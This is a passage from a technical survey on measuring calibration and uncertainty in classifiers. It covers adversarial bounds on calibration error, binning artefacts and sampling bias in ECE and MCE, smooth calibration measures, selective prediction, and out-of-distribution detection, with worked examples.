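$$\text{SUA}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[D\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\bigr)\bigr] - \lambda H\bigl(f(x)\bigr)$$

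D is a divergence between the two outputs, such as total variation. H is the entropy of the original output, and λ is the shift allowed per unit of entropy. A positive score means the output shifts more than the uncertainty in the original output allows.

The score makes sense only for changes that preserve the input's meaning, as Hiremath and Hiremath require. For the blurred dog, a model with the right probabilities has a shift of 0.3 and an entropy of 0 on the clean photograph, so it scores 0.3, the same as if it had made an error. The score also misses stable errors. A model that confidently gives the same answer to every phrasing of an ambiguous question scores about zero. Hiremath and Hiremath list this limitation and suggest checking for it separately.

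They also claim that positive scores imply an ECE above zero, apart from a slack term for bin width and sampling error. The swapping model is a counterexample. With total variation and their recommended λ of 1, its average score in group A is 0.384 − 0.325, or about 0.06, but its ECE is exactly zero. Their published proof doesn't establish the claim either, because they stop at the decisive step and then assert the result.

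They report that training a model to keep the score low raised its accuracy on altered questions from 61.8% to 73.1%, cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.058, and raised the AUROC for predicting its errors from 0.621 to 0.741. But they name neither the model nor the datasets, so these figures are weak evidence for this version of the idea. The idea itself, judging a shift against stated uncertainty, seems sound.

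### Bounds on the worst case

Random noise may miss the most damaging disturbances. An *adversarial* perturbation is a small input change chosen to mislead the model. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) looked for perturbations that alter a model's confidence but not its predicted class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, perturbations within a tiny size limit of 2/255 raised ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing accuracy. A network trained to resist attacks on its accuracy was less vulnerable, but its ECE still rose from 9.0% to 13.5%.

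A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed, so a guarantee requires bounds. *Randomised smoothing* provides them by adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the predictions. For each input, this gives a radius R within which the predicted class stays the same, and lower and upper limits, l and u, on the model's confidence, which bound how far that confidence can shift. These guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty, because the average comes from a sample.

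The worst possible Brier score follows directly. An attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of right predictions to l and raising that of wrong ones to u. If cₙ is 1 when prediction n is right and 0 when it is wrong, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[c_n(1-l_n)^2 + (1-c_n)\,u_n^2\bigr]$$

ECE is harder to bound because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose three of four predictions are right, and each one's confidence can move between 0.71 and 0.79, a range within a single bin. The attack that maximises the Brier score gives the right ones 0.71 and the wrong one 0.79. Their mean confidence is then 0.73, only 0.02 below the accuracy of 0.75. Setting all four to 0.79 doubles the gap to 0.04. Finding the worst case requires choosing both a confidence and a bin for every prediction, which Emde and colleagues do approximately, with a numerical solver. Their result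 is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound, because it can be too low if the solver misses the worst combination, or too high if no real perturbation produces the combination it finds.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the prediction is right and provably stays the same. A radius of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.9% of its range. The last column is for networks they trained further on perturbations chosen to damage calibration.

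| Radius | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst ECE, ordinary adversarial training | Estimated worst ECE, calibration-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The extra training helped at the two larger radii, but a worst-case ECE of 42% is still far too high to trust the probabilities. The estimate also covers only predictions with a certified class at that radius, so it leaves out the most fragile ones.

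The worst-case ECE depends on how far predictions can move, unlike the ECE under one fixed kind of noise. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and small perturbations can move any of its confidences to any value between 0.6 and 0.9. An attacker could give every right prediction a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.9, for an ECE of 0.525. If the confidences cannot move, the worst-case ECE equals the ordinary ECE.

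### Does robustness improve calibration?

If unstable predictions tend to be badly calibrated, making a model more stable might also fix its calibration. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) published an early study of this link, *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that perturbation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the images that needed the smallest perturbations had the highest ECE, nearly all of it due to overconfidence. The trend was generally the same on ImageNet, except that the images that needed the smallest perturbations were fairly well calibrated.

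They used this pattern to apply stronger label smoothing to training images that are easier to attack. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mean ECE fell from 16.7% to 6.4%, while smoothing every image equally gave about 10%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had nearly the same ECE, 6.5%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the method reached 6.9%, but the ensemble reached 4.2%.

These results compare images within one model, so they do not imply that more robust models are better calibrated. An earlier study by Grabinski and colleagues found that they were. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (2025) reproduced that finding on a similar set of networks, with an average ECE of 0.27 for ordinary models and 0.09 for adversarially trained ones. But across a broader and more varied set, adversarial training made calibration worse.

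Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, found that the two properties can come apart in either direction. Some of their CIFAR-10 networks obey a *Lipschitz constraint*, which means that the logits can change by at most L times the change in the input. ECE here is for clean images:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
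| Focal loss (less weight on easy examples) | 93.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% |
| Lipschitz constraint, L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% |

Focal loss gave good calibration but almost no robustness, while adversarial training did the reverse. The network with L = 1 was underconfident by 23 percentage points. Chiron and colleagues explain that if the true probabilities change sharply between similar inputs, a tightly constrained network's predictions cannot change enough to match them, so it has to spread its probability over more classes.

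The paper's method, LiST, fits a temperature on held-out data after each pass through the training set and divides L by it. This tightens the constraint when the model is overconfident and loosens it when the model is underconfident, until no temperature correction is needed. LiST had the lowest ECE in the comparison but was less robust than adversarial training.

Temperature scaling after training cannot replace a constraint on the network's Lipschitz constant L. Dividing the logits by T divides both the margin and L by T, so the radius within which the class provably stays the same, margin/(√2 L), does not change. However, the scaling does change how far the probabilities shift. Suppose noise reduces the gap between two logits from 4 to 2. Without scaling, the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.88, a shift of 0.10. With T = 2 the shift is 0.15, and with T = 10 it is 0.05, although the predicted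 class is equally hard to change in all three cases. An evaluator who compares the shifts of two models should therefore also report how often their predicted classes change.

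## Jumps and sampling error in the metrics themselves

A prediction shift is a change in the model's outputs. ECE and MCE can also change when the outputs hardly move, or when a few more predictions happen to fall into a nearly empty bin. If either metric rises on noisy inputs, an evaluator therefore has to work out how much of the rise comes from the model and how much from the measurement.

### A small change that moves the error by 0.49

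*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that predicts a 0.5 probability of being positive for both is perfectly calibrated, because half the inputs with that prediction are positive. If the model instead predicts 0.49 for the negative input and 0.51 for the positive one, the inputs no longer share a prediction, so calibration is measured separately for each. Both gaps are 0.49, so the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49. A smaller change, to 0.499 and 0.501, gives a slightly larger error of 0.499.

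The model has improved. It now ranks the positive input above the negative one, and its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The grouping loss has become calibration loss because the two inputs no longer share a prediction.

If a model is calibrated, a tiny change in its predictions can raise its true calibration error by at most slightly more than the average distance between the true probabilities and their mean in each level set. If all inputs in each level set have the same true probability, that distance is zero and the error does not jump. The error can jump even when the predicted classes stay the same. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every input, and is always right on half of them and right 60% of the time on the rest. If its confidence becomes 0.81 on the first half and 0.79 on the second, the error goes from 0 to 0.19.

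Błasiok and colleagues point out that a neural network probably gives a different output for every possible input, so each level set contains a single input. Suppose a network's outputs are all distinct but close to 0.8, and that 80% of the inputs are certain positives and the rest certain negatives. The network's true calibration error is 0.32, although most people would call it well calibrated.

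Binning hides the problem or exposes it, depending on where the edges fall. With an even number of equal-width bins there is an edge at 0.5, which separates 0.49 from 0.51. With an odd number up to 49, both predictions fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel. The table uses the original definition of ECE, based on the probability of the positive class:

| | Both inputs at 0.5 | Inputs at 0.49 and 0.51 |
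|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0 | 0.49 |
| ECE with 10 bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| ECE with 15 bins | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

More data would not settle which ECE to believe, because the difference between 0 and 0.49 has nothing to do with sampling.

### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

Sampling adds an error of its own. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin will differ a little from the confidence by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. For a calibrated model, the expected gap in a bin of n predictions with confidence c is approximately

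$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc}-\text{conf}\bigr| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,c(1-c)}{\pi n}}$$

Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidence close to 0.8, and an evaluator sorts them into bins that each hold the same number of predictions. The expected ECE is about 0.03 with 10 bins and about 0.06 with 40, although the true value is zero.

Too few bins cause the opposite error, because over- and underconfidence cancel within a wide bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* shows both effects in simulations where the true error is known, because the predictions were generated from smooth curves fitted to the outputs of ten real networks. The simulations used squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. The bias was worst for models close to perfect calibration, which are the ones researchers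 most want to compare. In a separate simulation, a test needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a true error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 it could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

This bias can look like a loss of robustness. The term c(1 − c) is larger when confidence is closer to 0.5, and a good model becomes less confident when its inputs are noisy. With 100 predictions per bin, a calibrated model has an expected gap of about 0.017 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.039 at 0.6. Noise that lowered both its confidence and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.6 would therefore more than double its measured ECE, even though the model remained calibrated.

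### How a few predictions can set MCE

Sampling error affects MCE more than ECE because MCE uses only the bin with the largest gap, which is often the bin with the fewest predictions. A bin that holds one prediction with confidence 0.55 has a gap of 0.45 if the prediction is right and 0.55 if it is wrong. In a test set of 10,000 predictions, such a bin makes MCE at least 0.45 but adds at most 0.00006 to ECE.

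Noise makes such bins more likely. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 clean inputs a confidence of 0.95. Noise then lowers the confidence on some of them to 0.6, and accuracy on those inputs falls to 60%, so the model remains perfectly calibrated. The expected values are:

| Predictions that move to 0.6 | True largest gap | Expected MCE | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
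| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The mildest noise gives by far the highest MCE, because it puts only five predictions in the new bin. An evaluator who plotted MCE against severity would see a peak at low severity and might look for a weakness that the model doesn't have.

An evaluator can check for this by using artificial labels to estimate how large MCE would be by chance, much as Mortier and colleagues did for ECE. Lane calls the method consistency resampling. An observed MCE within the range that a perfectly calibrated model would get is not evidence of miscalibration. With five predictions in a bin, that range is so wide that the check could easily miss real miscalibration, and only more data from that bin would help.

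Another option is to take the largest gap between *cumulative* totals, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does. For each confidence level, this metric sums confidence minus correctness over all predictions below that level and divides by the size of the test set. The result is the largest absolute value. Five predictions in 1,000 can then change the result by at most 0.005. However, the result no longer measures how wrong the worst group of predictions is, which is the main reason to report MCE.

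### Better bins and a correction for bias

The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Neural networks are usually very confident, so nearly all their predictions fall into one or two equal-width bins, as Nixon and colleagues observe. In the simulations described above, equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width ones for every binned estimator and dataset. Nixon and colleagues also found that equal-mass bins made rankings of recalibration methods more stable when the number of bins changed. But an equal-mass bin can be wide where predictions are rare, so it may average a few badly calibrated predictions with many well-calibrated ones.

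An evaluator still has to choose how many bins to use. The *monotonic sweep* makes the data decide:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into two equally full bins.
2. Check that accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next.
3. Add a bin and check again, until accuracy falls somewhere.
4. Compute the calibration error from the last division that passed.

A sensible model should be right more often when it is more confident, so if accuracy falls as confidence rises, the bins have probably become too small. On ten combinations of network and dataset, the sweep picked the best of three recalibration methods seven times, and standard ECE picked it three times. The true error was unknown for these networks, so "best" depends on the fitted curves.

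The assumption is less safe for corrupted inputs, since noise could make a model confidently wrong about some of them, so that accuracy no longer rises with confidence. The sweep would then stop early, leaving wide bins in which errors cancel.

A *debiased* estimate instead subtracts the part of the gap that chance should produce. This is easiest to see with squared gaps. In a bin of n predictions, the observed squared gap exceeds the true one on average by the variance of the observed accuracy, and an unbiased estimate of that variance gives

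$$(\text{acc}-\text{conf})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}{n-1}$$

If 22 of 25 predictions with confidence 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0064, and the correction of 0.0044 removes about two thirds of it. In the simulations, the sweep had less bias on realistic models, while the debiased estimate did better on perfectly calibrated ones. Neither method removes the jump at 0.5, because both still depend on which predictions share a bin.

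### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues deal with the jump by changing the question. Instead of asking how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, they ask how much one would have to change the predictions to make the model perfectly calibrated. For yes-or-no problems, the *distance from calibration* of a model f is

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(X)-g(X)\bigr|$$

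For the model with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated model predicts 0.5 for both inputs, so the distance is 0.01. This distance cannot jump, because it changes by at most 0.01 when predictions move by 0.01 on average. A large rise under noise therefore always implies a large shift in predictions. But predictions can also shift without changing the distance, as in the swapping model from the previous section, where it is zero before and after the predictions move.

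Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the data. The number of labelled inputs needed to estimate it from samples grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes estimation infeasible for photographs. An evaluator who sees only predictions and labels can't determine the distance, because two populations with the same predictions and labels can have different calibrated models nearby.

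A practical substitute is the *smooth calibration error*. With S for the stated probability and Y for the label, it is

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(S)\,(Y-S)\bigr]$$

where w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes by at most as much as its argument. Without that last condition, w could be 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which would give the true calibration error again. With the condition, w can differ by at most 0.02 between 0.49 and 0.51, so the smooth error of the example is only 0.005. A linear program computes it on a sample, and an estimate within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

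Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth error (smCE) is at most twice the distance from calibration, and that the distance is at most 4√(2 smCE). The second bound is weak, since a smooth error of 0.005 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.4. They also prove that no measure based on predictions and labels alone can avoid such a square root.

Predictions with a small smooth error can also lead to terrible decisions. If we reverse the example so that the negative input gets 0.51 and the positive one 0.49, the smooth error is still about 0.005, but someone who acts on every prediction above 0.5 is wrong every time, while someone who does the opposite is always right. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that such cases exist however small the smooth error is. In this example, the true calibration error is 0.51, which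 is large enough to reveal the problem.

For evaluators who want to keep their bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the edges together by a random amount. In the original example, the average ECE is then about 0.10 with bins of width 1/10 and 0.15 with width 1/15, instead of 0.49 and 0. They also recommend adding the bin width to the result. Apart from sampling error, the sum is never smaller than the distance from calibration, so a low value is evidence that the model is close to calibrated. With ten bins, however, no model can score below 0.1.

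### Smooth ECE and its bandwidth

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a bell-shaped weighting curve, or kernel, of width σ. At each point t between 0 and 1, the method averages the errors Y − S of all predictions, with the most weight on predictions near t, and then adds up the absolute averages:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-S)\,K_\sigma(t,S)\bigr]\Bigr|\,dt$$

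With smoothing, a slight change in a prediction changes the weights only slightly, whereas with binning it could move the prediction into another bin. But σ has much the same effect as bin width. For the predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, smooth ECE is 0.47 with σ = 0.005, 0.08 with σ = 0.05, and 0.04 with σ = 0.1. Błasiok and Nakkiran therefore choose σ automatically, setting it equal to the resulting error, about 0.06 in this example.

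*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the width at 0.05 for its reliability diagrams instead of choosing it automatically. Anyone who reports a smoothed error with a fixed width should state the width, just as they should state the number of bins for a binned error. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that smooth ECE diagrams do not show how sharp the predictions are, which made it harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression in its experiments.

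### A guaranteed bound, at the price of ten million labels

None of these estimates guarantees anything about the true calibration error, and none could without assumptions. The frequency of positive labels might change abruptly between any two neighbouring predictions, and no finite sample would show it. The second-order estimator described earlier avoids this problem by adding random noise to a model's outputs. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same idea for ordinary calibration of binary classifiers.

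Noise of width h mixes neighbouring predictions, so the curve relating predictions to frequencies has a slope of at most 1/(2h), whatever its original shape. Ciosek and colleagues then fit the curve on one part of the data, measure its average distance from the diagonal on the rest, and add allowances for fitting and sampling errors. The sum is an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability.

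With h = 1/64, the noise hardly reduced the classifiers' ability to rank positive cases above negative ones on film reviews, spam detection and CIFAR images. But it took about ten million labelled examples to bring the bound within about 0.02 of the true error. The margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 labelled scans would have a margin of roughly 0.2, which is too wide to be useful.

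As with the second-order estimator, the guarantee covers only the predictions with noise added, and their calibration error can be very different from that of the original predictions. Adding this noise to the predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 lowers the true calibration error from 0.49 to about 0.17.

In these tests, ordinary ECE came very close to the true value on three of four artificial problems, with far less data. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how much data was used, and an evaluator with real data can't tell which kind of problem they have.

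### Do the jumps occur in practice?

Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, defend ECE against much of this criticism. They accept that it is discontinuous and ask whether this affects published results. To find out, they define a version without jumps, *logit-smoothed ECE*, which adds random noise ξ to a model's raw score z before turning it into a probability:

$$\text{LS-ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|P\bigl(Y=1 \mid s(z+\xi)\bigr) - s(z+\xi)\Bigr|$$

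The function s converts scores to probabilities, and Y is 1 when the label is positive or, with several classes, when the prediction is correct. Because ξ spreads each score over a range, a small change in z changes the result only slightly.

On artificial data built like the two-input example, ordinary ECE jumped between about 0 and 0.5 as the number of bins alternated between even and odd. But when Chidambaram and colleagues tested pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ordinary ECE, logit-smoothed ECE and smooth ECE were nearly equal. They conclude that the theoretical flaws may be avoidable in practice, though they call the experiments preliminary.

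The result is plausible because the two-input example depends on predictions that cluster on either side of a bin edge and have opposite labels. A large image network's confidences spread over a continuous range, and its accuracy usually changes gradually along that range, so moving an edge slightly changes the ECE little. A published ECE of 16% for such a network is very unlikely to be an artefact of the metric's discontinuity.

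The defence is weaker for models with only a few distinct outputs, such as small decision trees, where a whole group of inputs can cross a bin edge together. It also doesn't cover MCE or small test sets. And measures with nearly equal values can still disagree about which of two similar methods is better. Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of recalibration methods depended heavily on the choice of measure, which can happen even when the measures nearly agree if the methods differ by a fraction of a percentage point. ECE on a large test set is therefore good enough to show that a network is badly overconfident, but not to rank two methods with ECEs of 1.3% and 1.5%.

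### Smoothing and the two piles of X-rays

These remedies estimate calibration more reliably, but none measures epistemic uncertainty. When a model gives every X-ray a probability of 0.5, the distance from calibration, the smooth calibration error and both smoothed versions of ECE have the same value for the ambiguous pile as for the mix of clear cases. Adding noise to the outputs does not distinguish the two cases, because the noise is unrelated to the labels and leaves the same mix of scans at every output. Evaluators apply these measures to an ensemble's average prediction, so the results, like ECE, do not reflect the spread of its members' predictions.

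In one respect the remedies remove information. Suppose a model gives half the scans in each pile 0.49 and the other half 0.51, and that in the pile of clear cases the scans at 0.51 are the ones that need a cast:

| | All scans ambiguous | Even mix of clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The true calibration error jumps only in the second pile, where the model has begun to give different predictions for scans that used to get the same one, but the predictions differ by far too little. The distance from calibration is stable because it doesn't measure this shortfall, so an evaluator who uses it needs another measure, such as a proper scoring rule, to see how much the model could still improve.

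## Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Even an exact measurement of calibration doesn't show whether a model's confidence helps anyone make a decision. Suppose two classifiers are each right 80% of the time. The first always gives a confidence of 0.8. The second gives 1.0 on 60% of inputs, where it is always right, and 0.5 on the rest, where it is right half the time. ECE and MCE are zero for both. Suppose also that a hospital's doctors have time to review 40% of the cases, and they take the least confident ones. The first classifier gives every case the same confidence, so the doctors have to choose arbitrarily, and 20% of the predictions they don't review are wrong. The second classifier's errors are all in the 40% of cases where its confidence is 0.5, so the doctors review all of them.

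The second classifier also does better under a proper scoring rule, with a Brier score of 0.10 against 0.16 for the first. But many researchers would rather directly test the decisions that the confidences support.

### Rejecting the least confident predictions

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the other inputs to a person. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those inputs, usually the error rate. Moving the threshold traces a *risk-coverage curve*, and the area under it is

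$$\text{AuRC} = \int_0^1 \text{risk}(\kappa)\,d\kappa$$

where κ is the coverage. The area is 0.200 for the first classifier and 0.047 for the second. The lowest possible value at 80% accuracy is 0.021, which requires rejecting every wrong prediction before any right one.

A related measure is the AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. The first classifier scores 0.5 and the second 0.875.

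Both tests use only the order of the confidences. If the second classifier gave 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 1.0 and 0.5, neither result would change, although its ECE would rise from zero to about 0.20. A hospital that reviews the least confident 40% would still review the same cases, but one that reviews every case below 0.9 would no longer review any and would miss all the errors.

The area also depends on accuracy. A third classifier that is right 95.5% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.955 has an area of 0.045, slightly better than the second, although its confidences don't help find its errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage at random, which few hospitals do. At 60% coverage the second classifier makes no errors and the third is wrong 4.5% of the time, while at full coverage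 the third is far better. The risk at the coverage a hospital can manage is therefore more useful than the area.

To remove the effect of accuracy, we can rescale the area so that 0 means the best possible order and 1 means a random order. The second classifier then scores 0.14 and the third scores 1.

A single confident error can also dominate the area under the risk-coverage curve. If the most confident of 1,000 predictions is wrong, it raises the selective risk at every coverage, most of all at low coverage, where few other predictions dilute it. It adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that the model both answers and gets wrong, so the top-ranked error counts only twice as much as the middle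 one.

### Risk and regret

Selective prediction rewards a model for rejecting inputs it would get wrong, whether through ignorance or chance. If a hospital mixes the two piles of X-rays, one clear to a doctor and one ambiguous, and can review only half the scans, the error rate on the rest is 50% whichever pile it reviews, even though a doctor can settle only the clear ones.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proposes plotting *regret* against coverage instead. Regret is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. It is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the clear ones, so reviewing the clear scans removes all the regret. Computing regret requires the true label probabilities, which in practice means labeling the same inputs repeatedly.

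They also prove how to choose inputs when a user wants to limit both risk and regret. With A for the true aleatoric and E for the true epistemic part of the expected loss, the best rule accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E \le \tau$$

for some threshold τ and some λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 both parts count equally, which is selective prediction, and at λ = 1 only the epistemic part counts. No single score is therefore best for every user.

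Unlike ECE, these curves can test an ensemble's spread, because the evaluator can rank inputs by any score. In the earlier example of an ensemble whose average is always 0.7, rejecting the inputs on which its members disagree lowers the error rate from 30% to 20%. But the curve depends only on the order of the spreads, so doubling every member's distance from the average would not change it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

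Because most datasets have one label per input, researchers often test epistemic uncertainty by *out-of-distribution detection*. They mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source and compute the probability that an input from the other source gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. The only label this test needs is the source of each input.

Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for out-of-distribution detection is the ratio of the two input densities, p_out(x)/p_in(x). This ratio doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't measure how much a classifier has left to learn about them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two cases in which a classifier's uncertainty doesn't show whether an input is out-of-distribution. An ordinary input can be ambiguous, so that a good classifier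 is rightly unsure about it, and a foreign input can have the features that separate the known classes, so that the classifier is confident about it. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on distance in the network's feature space reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

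When the test is detecting corrupted inputs, a classifier can score higher by being worse calibrated. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear photographs and 95% of slightly foggy ones, with a confidence of 0.95 on all of them. It scores 0.5 at detecting fog. If its confidence fell to 0.6 on every foggy photograph while its accuracy stayed the same, it would score a perfect 1, but its ECE on those photographs would rise from 0 to 0.35.

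The choice of foreign inputs matters too. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained 17 methods on data about white wines and used the methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. Most red wines lie far from the training data, and that distance alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.98. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking in a separate test against known epistemic uncertainty. But when the researchers compared red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the rankings no longer matched. An ensemble of networks had the highest AUROC, 0.67, while the two methods that had tracked the true uncertainty best scored 0.53 and 0.55.

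Some systems nonetheless abstain based on such a score alone. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that this rejects unusual inputs that are easy to classify. Their alternative treats "abstain" as an extra class, relabels the 5% most unusual validation inputs as members of that class, and fits a curve that puts the unfamiliarity score on the same scale as the other logits. The system can then still classify a moderately unfamiliar image if the image is very clear. The field uses the word "epistemic" loosely, and in this paper it refers to how unusual an input is rather than to uncertainty about its label probabilities.

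### Do separate estimates serve separate tasks?

If a model could report its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, a user could pick whichever suited the decision. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether existing methods allow this. It compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and, for all but one method, ImageNet.

Twelve of the methods give a distribution over probabilities, so the formula described earlier can split their total entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods and as high as 0.99 for some, so sorting images by either part would give a similar order. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) also reports correlations of up to 0.91 between the two.

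No method was best at everything:

- The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, was best at detecting corrupted images. It could not tell right predictions from wrong ones on clean images. It had also been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage vanished at the next level.
- Evidential networks were best at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. They lost this lead when the measure was the average accuracy over all coverages, because the networks themselves were less accurate.
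- Temperature scaling and the Laplace method greatly improved ECE but ranked errors no better than an ordinary network.
- Nearly all methods had a similar, modest rank correlation with disagreement among human annotators, between 0.37 and 0.46.

The results also depended on the dataset. In nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Mild corruption left ECE mostly unchanged on ImageNet but raised it markedly for some methods on CIFAR-10. Results on small images are therefore weak evidence about robustness on other datasets.

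Mucsányi and colleagues suggest building the two estimates from different methods. The Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.15. But two independent random number generators would have no correlation, so a low correlation is not evidence that either estimate is right.

A high correlation also does not prove that the estimates are wrong. Paplhám and colleagues note that the true quantities may be correlated, for instance if a model errs mostly on ambiguous inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this and estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45.

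Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, could check the point directly because they generated the outcomes from known random functions, using the inputs of 13 real datasets. The true noise and the true variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. For all but one of the 16 methods they list, the correlation between the two estimates was at most 0.15 above the true one. The excess was larger when the target also included the model's systematic error, which every method tracked less well than the variance. That fits the earlier objection that spread leaves out mistakes all the members share. These were regression problems on tabular data, so the results weaken the ImageNet finding but don't overturn it.

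The later work supports the benchmark's broader claim that different tasks favour different methods. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, which has repeated human labels for each image. The ranking by regret was largely unlike the rankings by out-of-distribution detection and by *active learning*, in which a model selects the inputs whose labels would help it most. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Each task's ranking was stable when they retrained the models, so chance does not explain the differences between tasks.

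### Recalibrating doubtful predictions separately

A developer who mainly wants to avoid confident errors can aim for that directly, even at the expense of ECE. Gharoun and colleagues do so with a recalibration method that treats doubtful predictions differently:

1. For each image, find the 20 images with the most similar features in a held-out set, and see how much probability the network gave to their true classes.
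2. Use this to set a local cut-off, and list the classes whose probability for the new image exceeds it.
3. If the list contains only the predicted class, trust the prediction and recalibrate it with ordinary isotonic regression.
4. Otherwise treat it as doubtful, and pull its probabilities towards an equal split among all classes.

They then call a prediction "certain" if its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is below a threshold. These are the results for CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, a network called BiT and a threshold of 0.4:

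| Method | ECE | MCE | Wrong but certain | Right and certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 9.7% | 25.4% | 4.3% | 54.3% |
| Focal loss | 3.6% | 11.9% | 5.3% | 58.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 2.0% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 63.0% |
| Separate treatment | 6.5% | 21.7% | 2.4% | 50.5% |

Isotonic regression has the lowest ECE and MCE but the highest rate of confident errors. The new method cuts that rate by 65%, from 6.7% to 2.4% of all predictions, although it more than triples ECE.

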